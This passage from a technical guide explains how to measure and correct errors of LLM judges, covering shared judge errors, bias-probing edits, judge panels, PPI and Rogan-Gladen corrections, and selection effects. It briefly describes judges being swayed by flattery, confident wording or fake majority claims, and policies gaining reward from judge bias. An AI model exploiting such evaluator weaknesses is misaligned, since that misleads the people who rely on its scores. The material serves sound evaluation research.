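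Rescoring cannot reveal an error that all the judges share, because the calculation attributes it to the items or to the overall average. Sunkavalli's 12 judges scored the essays 88 points below the human scores on average, and adding similar judges would only give a more precise estimate of the same low average. A large item × judge interaction also does not prove that a judge's errors follow content, because the errors could recur on the same items without those items having anything in common. Human labels are needed both to detect shared errors and to test whether a judge's errors follow content.

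### Signed differences within slices

For each item in the calibration sample, the evaluator subtracts the human score from the judge's score, keeping the sign. Random errors tend to cancel when these differences are averaged over a slice, such as all answers above a certain length, so the average shows whether the judge overrates or underrates that kind of text. The evaluator can start with slices by topic, language, length, style and the model that wrote the text. For yes/no verdicts, the evaluator compares false positive and false negative rates across slices. This would have revealed the gap in annotator 2's sensitivity, which was 75% for treated patients and 99% for the others, with about 100 true cases in each group.

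Graded scores can need more labels than that. After Sunkavalli corrected for each judge's average offset, the typical error on an essay was still about 160 points. With errors that large, the average difference has a 95% margin of about ±31 points in a slice of 100 essays and ±63 in a slice of 25. Checking 20 slices at the usual 5% level will also produce about one false alarm, so it is worth labeling a fresh batch before acting on a surprising result.

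In the multilingual test *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), native speakers labeled 68,067 answers to riddles from 57 communities, and two judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored a large sample of them. Overall, the judges agreed with the native speakers about as well as native speakers agreed with each other, with a kappa of about 0.8. But each judge rejected 25% to 29% of the correct answers that differed from the reference answer, compared with only about 5% of the answers that people had simply marked correct. A policy trained on such a judge would get more reward for matching the reference than for giving a different correct answer.

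Agreement also varied by language, from a kappa of 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. This is weaker evidence of content-dependent error because kappa depends on how many answers are correct, and models solved few of the Swahili riddles. The human labels also varied in reliability, with kappas between two native speakers ranging from 0.59 for Ukrainian to 1.00 for Luganda.

The most worrying result is that the two judges both accepted some answers from strong models that native speakers had rejected: 9.0% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6.9% of those by GPT-5.5. Nguyen and colleagues call this leniency. A judge's preference for its own model family cannot fully explain it, because the DeepSeek judge also accepted these answers.

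But human error could produce much of the same pattern. Suppose native speakers wrongly reject 2% of correct answers. For a model that is right 80% of the time, about 7% of the rejected answers (1.6 of every 21.6) are then actually correct. For a model that is right 20% of the time, only 0.5% are. Even a perfect judge would look lenient toward the stronger model, because it would accept these wrongly rejected answers. Another native speaker should check the disputed answers before anyone concludes that a judge favors strong models.

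Grouping essays by their human scores can make an unbiased judge look biased. The essays with the lowest human scores include many that the human happened to underrate, so even an unbiased judge would tend to score them higher. This may explain part of the pattern Sunkavalli found, in which judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. For four sets of English essays, each scored by two trained people, Sunkavalli sorted the essays by one person's score and compared the judges with the other person's. The judges still compressed the scale on two sets, but the effect was absent on one and reversed on another.

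### Editing one property at a time

A slice may show that a judge overrates long answers, but long answers can differ in other ways, for instance because stronger models write them. Researchers can test the effect of length itself by lengthening a text without improving it and scoring both versions several times. If the average score rises, the judge is responding to length. When a language model does the rewriting, it may leave other traces of style, so a neutral paraphrase by the same model is a useful control. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* uses this approach by rewriting documents in the style of Wikipedia, and Haverals and Martin's experiment does so by switching authorship labels.

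In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a test suite called JudgeBiasBench from pairs of answers for which people had picked the better one. To test a stylistic property, such as confident wording, they had a model remove it from the better answer and add it to the worse one. They kept only the edited pairs in which a stronger model still preferred the better answer. They then counted how often a judge that had chosen correctly before an edit chose wrongly afterwards.

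The suite covers 12 biases. Seven concern style: length, citations of authorities, attractive formatting, confidence, flattery, emotional tone and specific detail. The others involve the order of the answers, a claim that most people prefer the worse answer, a phrase that makes the later answer look like a second thought, and statements of gender or race.

| Judge | Accuracy before edits | Correct verdicts that became wrong | Wrong verdicts that became correct | Net loss of accuracy |
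|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.1% | 1,087 | 118 | 21.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 766 | 303 | 10.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 444 | 222 | 4.9 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 384 | 291 | 2.1 points |

Each judge evaluated 4,504 pairs. Zhou and colleagues' main measure is the share of correct verdicts that became wrong, which was 35.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This measure probably overstates the bias of the better judges, because some verdicts on close pairs would change after any edit. The changes from wrong to correct give a rough idea of how many. But the net loss of correct verdicts can hide a specific weakness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 22.1% of its correct verdicts in the formatting test but only 1.7% in the test of specific detail.

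High accuracy on unedited pairs did not guarantee robustness. Two reward models had accuracies of 83.1% and 83.0%, but edits overturned 23.3% of one model's correct verdicts and 11.4% of the other's. The real rates may be higher, because the researchers checked the edits with a language model and dropped any pair where it preferred the worse answer after the edit. Some of those edits may have misled the checking model without changing which answer was better.

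These judges are all old, but newer ones still respond to irrelevant properties. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when two answers swapped places, compared with 32.0% for the small Qwen3-1.7B. In Anand's pairwise comparisons, systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answers came first.

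Editing the style of answers cannot reveal gaps in a judge's knowledge. Zhou and colleagues do not count it as bias when a judge prefers an answer that gives the square root of 36 as 7. But if such an error recurs on arithmetic questions, it is still systematic for someone optimizing the scores, and breaking the results down by topic should reveal it.

### Averaging reruns and adding judges

Averaging repeated scores from one judge removes sampling noise, and averaging over paraphrases also reduces the effect of prompt wording. Neither removes errors the judge makes every time. When Yang and colleagues took majority votes over repeated verdicts by Qwen3-1.7B on an adversarial test, accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The errors of repeated votes by the Qwen3 judges correlated at 0.94 or more, so the extra votes mostly repeated the first. The correlation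 was lower for the MiniMax judges but still high, at 0.66 to 0.71.

Adding different judge models helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose the errors of k judges all have variance s², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of the average error adds up k variances and k(k − 1) covariances and divides by k²:

(k × s² + k(k − 1) × r × s²) / k² = s² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

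With n independent judges it would be s²/n. Setting these equal and solving for n gives

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The effective number of judges equals k when r is 0 and approaches 1/r as k grows when r is positive. With a correlation of 0.4, even a hundred judges are equivalent to no more than 2.5 independent ones. The formula covers only how errors vary around their average, so r stays the same if all the judges overrate every text by ten points.

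*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and their answers were compared with the majority label of 100 people. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth only 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. The first five judges alone were worth 1.96.

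All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. About half of the wrong labels on these pairs marked a contradiction where there was none, so the shared errors leaned toward one label. When all nine judges gave the same label, it was wrong 9% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli estimated that the difficulty of the sentence pairs explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall against independent judges. Shared errors also limit juries that supply rewards.

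*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) found that errors were more correlated among strong judges than among weaker ones. The weaker judges were five small open-weight models, each given two styles of prompt to make ten judges. Their errors correlated at 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right on 92% of the same pairs, compared with 63% for the weaker judges. But their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges.

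Wrong reference labels could account for some of that 0.56. When a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong on the same item, which makes the judges' errors look correlated. If 5% of the labels are wrong and three judges make independent errors on about 3% of items, each judge would appear to be 92% accurate and their apparent errors would correlate at 0.56. The same wrong labels would add only about 0.02 to the correlation for judges that appear to be 63% accurate.

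Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation, but they report this for the ten weaker judges, where one would expect little effect. A second dataset, about safety, gives better evidence that the frontier models share errors. The three models were 71% accurate on it, and their errors correlated at 0.60. If the judges' errors were independent, nearly a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong to produce that correlation. Before calculating r, it is still worth rechecking the labels on items that all the strong judges seem to get wrong.

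Mixing judges of different abilities made their errors more independent. Adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83 on the first dataset and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three frontier models from different companies reached 93.3% by themselves, so the panel with the most independent errors was not the most accurate.

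Treating every vote on a pair as separate evidence also exaggerates certainty. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 answer pairs and tested whether the judges' votes favored one side. In up to 28% of samples, the difference was significant when every vote was counted separately but not when each pair was counted as one observation.

Messing's results are more favorable to panels. Messing averaged scores over three judges and five prompts on 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Averaging raised agreement with the human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% for graded scores, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% for pairwise verdicts. Messing compared the panel with single-judge scoring, whereas Kohli compared a panel with its best member. Finding the best member requires human labels, so without them a panel is the safer choice.

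A panel's disagreements can also show which answers people should review. In *CulturalRiddles*, two native speakers disagreed on 27% of the answers that divided the two judges, more than eight times the rate on the other answers. But the judges shared about two thirds of their errors, which a review limited to disagreements would miss. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses this for factual claims by checking high-risk acceptances against evidence, even when the panel agrees.

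## Correcting an average score with a sample of human labels

A calibration sample can correct a judge's average score for the judge's errors without human labels for every item. One family of methods estimates the judge's error rates and uses them to work back from the share of items the judge accepted to the true share. The other measures the average gap between human and judge scores on the calibration sample and adds it to the judge's average on the remaining items. In the simplest case the two methods give the same answer, but they rest on different assumptions and need different numbers of human labels.

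### Inverting the error rates

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the first correction in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For a yes/no judge, the relation from the first section is

reported share = false-positive rate + J × true share

and rearranging gives

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / J

The judge in the running example accepts 62% of answers, so the corrected share is (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.60.

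The reported share and both error rates are only estimates, and a confidence interval has to allow for all three. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the variance as

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the share of n items that the judge accepts, t is the corrected share, f is the false-positive rate measured on m₀ wrong items, and s is the sensitivity measured on m₁ correct ones. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance to each side. A small calibration sample may contain no errors of one kind, and the formula would then include no uncertainty about that error rate. To avoid this, the paper adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each rate.

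The method assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the calibration sample as on the items to be corrected. The two sets can contain different shares of correct answers, so an evaluator may label extra correct or incorrect answers, depending on which contribute more uncertainty. But choosing calibration items by the judge's verdict would distort both error rates.

### Adding the average difference

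Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023. It starts from an identity that holds for any scores, graded or yes/no:

true average = average judge score + average of (human label − judge score)

The judge's scores on the large set give the first term and the calibration sample gives the second. If the calibration sample averages 0.61 by the judge and 0.59 by humans, the difference is −0.02, and a judge average of 0.62 becomes 0.60. The variance also has two parts:

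variance = variance of judge scores / n + variance of (human − judge) / m

Cheap judge scores shrink the first part, but only more human labels (m) shrink the second.

PPI requires the calibration sample to be drawn at random from the items whose average one wants, but it makes no assumption about the judge's errors, which may depend on content in any way.

With a poor judge, the differences can vary more than the human labels do, and PPI then gives a wider interval than the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by choosing how much weight, λ, to give the judge:

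estimate = human average on calibration sample + λ × (judge average on other items − judge average on calibration sample)

In the example, the judge's average is one point lower on the calibration sample than elsewhere, so the sample probably contains slightly worse answers than the rest. Ordinary PPI sets λ = 1 and adds the whole point to the human average of 0.59, while λ = 0 leaves that average unchanged. The best λ is roughly the covariance of the human labels and judge scores divided by the variance of the judge scores.

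### Precision and transfer

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that Rogan-Gladen fits the same formula with λ = 1/J. The table applies each method to the running example, with 200 human-labeled answers and another 2,000 with only a judge score. The last column reuses those 200 labels on the harder tasks, where 10% of answers are correct and the judge accepts 27%.

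| Method | λ | 95% margin on the original tasks | Estimate on the harder tasks (truth: 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | ±6.8 points | 60% |
| PPI++ | 0.65 | ±5.0 points | 37% |
| PPI | 1 | ±5.6 points | 25% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.43 | ±7.4 points | 10% |

On the original tasks, Rogan-Gladen does worse than using the human labels alone. It uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores the direct evidence that about 60% of the sampled answers are correct. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also proved that for yes/no labels PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest variance possible. Using maximum likelihood to fit the true share of correct answers and both error rates jointly to all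 the data does equally well. Modeling error rates therefore isn't inherently wasteful, as long as the calibration sample also counts towards the average.

A single λ can be too crude for graded scores, because the human average may not rise in a straight line with the judge's score. The evaluator can instead compute the average human score for each judge score, use those averages as predictions, and then correct them with the calibration sample. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, this gave narrower intervals than PPI++ when the relationship was curved.

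They also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, using three pairs of models, two judges and human labels for a random 10% of the comparisons. The average interval for a win rate was 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan-Gladen, which is most of the possible range. The judges, whose J was between 0.14 and 0.46, did not appear to help even with PPI++. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given narrower 90% intervals, about 0.23 to 0.26 wide.

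On the harder tasks, the ranking of the methods reverses. The judge's error rates have not changed, so Rogan-Gladen recovers the true 10%. PPI subtracts only two points, because the judge's average was two points too high on the original tasks, but it is 17 points too high on the harder ones. PPI++ does even worse because it gives more weight to the old human average. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* favors Rogan-Gladen for this reason, since evaluators often label a calibration set once and keep using it as new test data arrive.

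That advantage disappears if the error rates change. The second model in the first section was right 60% of the time, but its confident wrong answers raised its score to 68%. Correcting with the first model's error rates gives (0.68 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.69, which is further from the true 0.60 than the raw score. PPI with the first model's labels gives 0.66.

A fresh random sample from the items of interest is therefore worth paying for, and PPI++ makes the best use of it. Rogan-Gladen suits cases where the only calibration sample available is an old one and there is good reason to think that only the share of correct answers has changed. The judge's scores alone cannot confirm that nothing else has changed, because a rise in the share of answers it accepts could come from better answers or from a higher false-positive rate.

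### Comparing two models

The gap between two models is often smaller than the margin of error on either score. If each model has its own calibration sample and a margin of ±5 points, the margin on the gap is about ±7. Testing both models on the same questions usually reduces that margin, and an interval for the gap should account for the pairing. Fiedler does this by bootstrapping, recomputing the estimate on many resampled versions of the data while keeping the two models' answers to each question together.

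Sharing one calibration sample halves the labeling cost but adds a worse problem. Under Rogan-Gladen, the estimated gap becomes the reported gap divided by J. This restores a true gap that the judge has shrunk, but it also magnifies any gap that comes from unequal error rates. In the example above, a false lead of 6 points grows to 8.6. (Unequal error rates can reorder a longer ranking in the same way.)

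Fiedler found a severe case on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with an answer key. Two judges read the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without seeing the models' final answers, and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, judged by Mistral Large | 95% interval |
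|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates from Qwen only | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting both models with Qwen's error rates nearly tripled an error that was already in the wrong direction, and the interval did not reveal the problem. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the size, as it did with the other judge. With a judge this weak, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human labels (here, the answer key), and both judges were calibrated on the same random third of the questions. An unrepresentative sample of questions could therefore explain both overestimates.

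Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with an interval for the difference. A clear difference rules out sharing a calibration sample, as it did in biology, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that sharing is safe. On the math questions, the interval included zero with both judges, yet shared correction put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind when the models were practically tied. The check also requires labels for both models, so it involves much of the labeling that sharing was meant to avoid.

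### The limit on how many labels a judge can save

With unlimited judge scores, the variance of PPI++ approaches

(variance of human labels / m) × (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between human labels and judge scores. Human labels alone would reach the same precision with m / (1 − r²) of them. A judge therefore multiplies the value of each human label by at most 1 / (1 − r²), however many items it scores. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that for yes/no scores no other unbiased method can beat this, provided it uses only the scores and labels and not the content of the items.

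If the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, r² cannot exceed one half, so the judge can save at most half the human labels.

Suppose the judge in the running example evaluates a strong model that is right 90% of the time. The judge agrees with the truth on 89% of the answers, which is below the model's score, so the limit applies. Out of 100 answers it rejects 17, of which nine are correct, so a rejection is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Here r² is 0.31 and each human label counts as about 1.45 labels. On the original tasks, the limit does not apply because the judge's agreement is 86% and the model's score is only 60%. Even so, r² happens to be about 0.50, and the multiplier is 2.0. On the harder tasks, the multiplier falls to 1.3.

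In experiments on the question-answering test MMLU and on MT-Bench, the multiplier for yes/no judging stayed below two except when strong judges evaluated the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Replacing the judge's yes or no with the probability it assigned to the evaluated model's answer helped somewhat. The theorem does not depend on these models, which are several generations old, but how often its condition holds may have changed since then. Dorner and colleagues note that a judge can save more than half the labels when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when plenty of data is available to train a specialized evaluator.

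A judge can agree with the truth often and still save no human labels. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and a judge accepts a random 95% of the answers. The judge agrees with the truth 90.5% of the time and its average score is correct, but r is zero, so it saves no labels. An evaluator who already has a calibration sample can compute r from it to decide whether the judge is worth using to estimate an average.

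### Regressions on judged labels

Researchers often use judged labels in a regression, for example to test whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than another's. Subtracting the average error from every label would not correct this comparison, because it shifts both groups equally. In Yang and Wang's simulation, it would leave the false difference between treated and untreated patients unchanged.

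Design-based supervised learning, which Naoki Egami and colleagues proposed in 2023, corrects the labels document by document. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, describe how it works. The researcher picks documents for human coding at random, with known probabilities. A prediction of the human label then covers every document. It may be the judge's own label or come from a model trained on the human-coded documents, as long as that model never predicts a document it was trained on. When the judged label is the outcome of the regression, each document gets a corrected label:

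- without human coding: corrected label = prediction
- with human coding: corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of selection

Suppose the prediction is 1, the human label would be 0, and the document has a 10% chance of being selected for human coding. The corrected label is 1 if the document is not selected and 1 + (0 − 1)/0.1 = −9 if it is. Its expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0, which is the human label. The same holds within every group of documents, so the regression gives, on average, the same result as it would with human labels for every document. If the judged label is a predictor instead of the outcome, the method applies the same correction to the equations that determine the regression's coefficients.

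The method is called "design-based" because its guarantee comes from the researcher's sampling plan. Poor predictions make the result less precise but do not bias it. The researcher can also sample difficult documents for coding at a higher rate, because dividing by each document's probability of selection corrects for the uneven sampling.

### The "LLM hacking" study

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of how uncorrected labels affect conclusions. It used 18 language models to produce 13 million labels for 37 annotation tasks from published social science datasets, with several prompts per task. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with human labels and once with each set of model labels. It counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels showed a significant difference that the human labels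 did not, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

The rate of wrong conclusions was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. GPT-4o was the best of the 18 models.

| Situation according to the human labels | GPT-4o's error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | Finds one | 26.3% |
| Significant difference | Misses it | 31.7% |
| Significant difference | Finds the opposite | 4.3% |

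The overall rate averages the first row with the sum of the other two, which assumes that half of all hypotheses describe real differences, so it does not estimate how many published findings are wrong. The human result is also an imperfect standard, because a few changed labels can move a p-value from 0.04 to 0.06, and a second team of human coders would presumably have overturned some conclusions too. Errors peaked near the 0.05 threshold but remained common far from it. On several tasks, the models did worse than randomly scattered errors would have at the same accuracy, which suggests that their errors were related to the groups being compared. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

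Prompt wording mattered little on average. But by choosing among the tested models and prompts, a dishonest researcher could produce a statistically significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none.

Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using human labels to reduce these errors. Using 100 human labels alone gave a false positive rate of around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without correction. Design-based supervised learning and a related method brought false positives down to the intended level, but raised the rate of missed effects by as much as 60 percentage points.

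This loss of statistical power is a real drawback, though it comes partly from reporting uncertainty more accurately. Uncorrected model labels give narrow intervals because the regression treats every label as correct. Correction widens the intervals to reflect how few human labels there are, and small effects then fail to reach significance. The judge's labels cannot make up for the shortage of human labels, for much the same reason that they can replace only a limited number of them when estimating an average. A researcher who mainly wants to avoid false discoveries should still use the correction. A researcher screening for effects to study later might skip it, but should then treat the results as leads.

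### Errors in the human labels

All these corrections move the judge's average towards the human average, so any errors in the human labels carry over into the corrected score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* assumes that annotators agree or have settled their disagreements. Baumann and colleagues dropped the texts on which annotators disagreed and treated the remaining labels as free of error. This makes the experiment cleaner, but it excludes the texts that cause the most trouble in real projects.

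On the original tasks, moderate human error does limited harm. Suppose coders mislabel 5% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, independently of the judge. They would mark 59% of answers correct when 60% are, and both PPI and Rogan-Gladen would give 59%. The interval would be centered one percentage point too low, and more labels from the same coders would narrow it without correcting the error.

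Reusing the calibration sample elsewhere is riskier. Measured against these coders' labels, the judge's false-positive rate appears to be 25% instead of 20%, because some of the answers they rejected were correct, and its J appears to be 0.63 instead of 0.70. On the harder tasks, where the judge's average score is 27%, the Rogan-Gladen correction then gives (0.27 − 0.251) / 0.625, or about 3%. The true share is 10%, and the coders would have said 14%. Rogan-Gladen's main advantage is that it still works when the share of correct answers changes, but this depends on nearly error-free human labels.

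Having several people label each item and settle their disagreements reduces random mistakes. Any recheck of the labels needs to cover a random sample of the items on which human and judge agree, as well as the items on which they disagree. Rechecking only the disagreements costs less, but it leaves the mistakes they share uncorrected and makes the judge look better than it is. If expert labels are scarce, crowd workers can replace the judge as the cheap, biased source, with a smaller expert sample to correct them. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit also applies to crowd workers.

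### Correction without gold labels

Sometimes nobody can supply gold labels, which are labels good enough to treat as the truth. In August 2026, Egami and Shin published a method that instead uses labels from at least three imperfect labelers, which may be models or people.

The labelers' patterns of agreement are enough to work out their error rates if the labelers err independently once the true label is fixed. Three labelers who each answer yes or no can produce eight patterns, and since the shares of the eight must add up to one, seven of them are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns: the true share of positives, three sensitivities and three false-positive rates. The seven shares determine these unknowns, except that swapping the true positives and true negatives would fit the shares equally well. Assuming that one chosen labeler says yes more often to true positives than to true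 negatives rules out the swap.

The method then rescales each label in the manner of Rogan-Gladen:

rescaled label = (label − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the judge in the running example, an acceptance becomes (1 − 0.20)/0.70 = 1.14 and a rejection becomes −0.29. These values average exactly 1 over correct answers and exactly 0 over wrong ones. With three labelers, the method combines the rescaled labels M₁, M₂ and M₃ as

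M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃

which has the same averages but is much less sensitive to small mistakes in the estimated error rates. The result takes the place of the true label in the regression.

The method depends on the independence assumption. Egami and Shin relax the classical version by allowing error rates to vary with observed features of the text, such as its length, its difficulty or a numerical summary of its content. The method then allows labelers to share errors only if those features explain them. If three judges all accept confident wrong answers and nothing in the data captures confidence, the method will count many of those answers as correct. Kohli and Hossain and colleagues found correlated errors among LLM judges, which makes this a serious concern, especially for the strongest models.

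Egami and Shin suggest using models from different families, varying the prompts at random, and treating models from the same family as a single labeler. Human coders who cannot see the other labels are useful even if they are less accurate than the models, since they are likely to make different mistakes. With four or more labelers, there are more observed patterns than unknowns, so a researcher can check whether the statistical model fits and whether different sets of three labelers give similar results, although passing these checks does not prove independence.

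In a simulation based on 12,973 political advertisements, 95% intervals from three labelers contained the true value 94.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a majority vote. The simulation made the labelers' errors independent, so it confirms only that the method works when its assumption holds. A more informative test used 1,412 real complaints about Chinese officials to examine whether officials were less likely to report a complaint upward if it accused prefecture-level authorities of wrongdoing. With expert labels for every complaint, the regression coefficient was −1.04.

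| Labels used | Estimated coefficient | Share of 95% intervals containing −1.04 |
|---|---|---|
| One model at a time, uncorrected | −1.87 to −0.39 | 15% to 57% |
| Three models, no gold labels | −0.84 | 86% |
| Design-based supervised learning, 500 gold labels | −1.28 | 98% |

Combining three models without gold labels did far better than using any one of them uncorrected, but the intervals still missed the true value more often than the intended 5%. Egami and Shin recommend collecting gold labels, even a few, when independence is seriously doubtful. Design-based supervised learning can then use the three-labeler result as its prediction, so the gold labels correct any error from assuming independence.

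### Averages and single items

None of these corrections identifies the items the judge got wrong. After Rogan-Gladen corrects 62% to 60%, the judge in the running example still accepts the same 62 answers, eight of them wrong. Rescaling gives each of those 62 the same value of 1.14, and PPI lowers all scores by the same two points. Neither changes which answer scores highest, and GRPO would cancel either adjustment. Design-based supervised learning gives documents different corrections, but a corrected label of −9 reflects the 10% chance of selection and does not mean that the document is much worse than one labeled 0.

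The corrections also apply only to the set of items used to estimate them. If someone keeps only the answers the judge accepted, 13% of which are wrong, a two-point correction estimated on all 100 answers would miss most of the error.

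## What choosing the highest score does to error

Selecting for high scores favors items with positive errors. If the target and the error are independent and normally distributed, a short formula gives the size of this effect.

### The selection formula

Suppose each score is the target plus a random error that averages zero. For two normally distributed quantities of this kind, the expected value of one given the other lies on a straight line. The slope of the line for predicting the target from the score is their covariance divided by the variance of the scores. The error is unrelated to the target, so it adds nothing to the covariance, which is just the variance of the target:

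slope = variance of target / (variance of target + variance of error) = reliability

Since target and score have the same average, this gives

expected target = average + reliability × (score − average)

The formula holds at every score, so it applies to any selection rule based only on the score, such as keeping the best of n answers or every answer above a cut-off.

When everything is measured in standard deviations of the target, the scores of a judge with a reliability of 0.36 have a variance of 1/0.36 = 2.78 and a standard deviation of 1.67. The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.77 standard deviations above the average, so the best-scoring of 16 answers scores about 1.77 × 1.67 = 2.95 above average. Of that, the expected true gain is 0.36 × 2.95 = 1.06, and the other 1.89 is error.

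| Answers per prompt | Gain in score | True gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.72 | 0.62 | 1.10 |
| 16 | 2.95 | 1.06 | 1.89 |
| 64 | 3.90 | 1.40 | 2.50 |
| 1,000 | 5.40 | 1.94 | 3.46 |

In this example, choosing from more answers keeps improving the chosen answer, but by much less than its score rises. With 16 answers, a perfect judge would achieve a gain of 1.77, and this judge achieves 60% of it. That share is the square root of the reliability, which is also the correlation between score and target.

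The reliability used in the formula must be measured among the items being compared. Among answers to the same prompt, Landesberg's judge had a correlation of 0.27 with the reference scores, so the formula predicts it would capture about 27% of the possible gain, and it captured 21%. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) tested the formula on models that rewrite their own instructions. The predicted ratio of true to measured gain was off by 0.064 on average, and was too high where the true differences had heavy tails.

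### The optimizer's curse

Items chosen for an extreme score tend to have less extreme true values, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Smith and Winkler (2006) described in *The Optimizer's Curse* how the option with the highest estimate is worth less than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

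The disappointment shrinks as the options move apart, but slowly. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper, if the true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and is still disappointed by 0.54 on average. At two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. (The original paper had put the disappointment at only 0.22 and 0.05.)

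Overstating the winner's value is a different problem from choosing the wrong winner. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about randomized experiments, points out that regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option, depends only on which option is chosen, not on its estimated value. When all three options are worthless, the overstatement is 0.85 and the regret is zero. In the best-of-16 example, the overstatement is 1.89 and the regret is 0.71, which is the best option's value (1.77) minus the chosen option's value (1.06).

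Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which in the normal case means shrinking each score toward the average, as the formula does. This removes the overstatement, but it reduces regret only if some scores are more reliable than others, because otherwise the order stays the same. Suppose one answer scores 3 above average on a single call and another averages 2 above over ten calls. If a single call has a reliability of 0.36 and errors are independent between calls, the ten-call average has a reliability of 0.85. The expected targets are 1.08 and 1.70 above average, so the answer with the lower score is the better choice.

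### When harder selection stops helping

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens:

- Regressional: selecting for a high score also selects for error, as in the formula above.
- Extremal: selection reaches items so unusual that the relation between score and target no longer holds.
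- Causal: someone changes a property that went along with quality without causing it. Good answers may be longer because they contain more information, but padding an answer does not improve it.
- Adversarial: someone with other goals exploits the measure, for example a website owner who writes pages to please a filter.

Regressional and extremal effects need only selection. Causal and adversarial effects require somebody, or a training process, to change the items.

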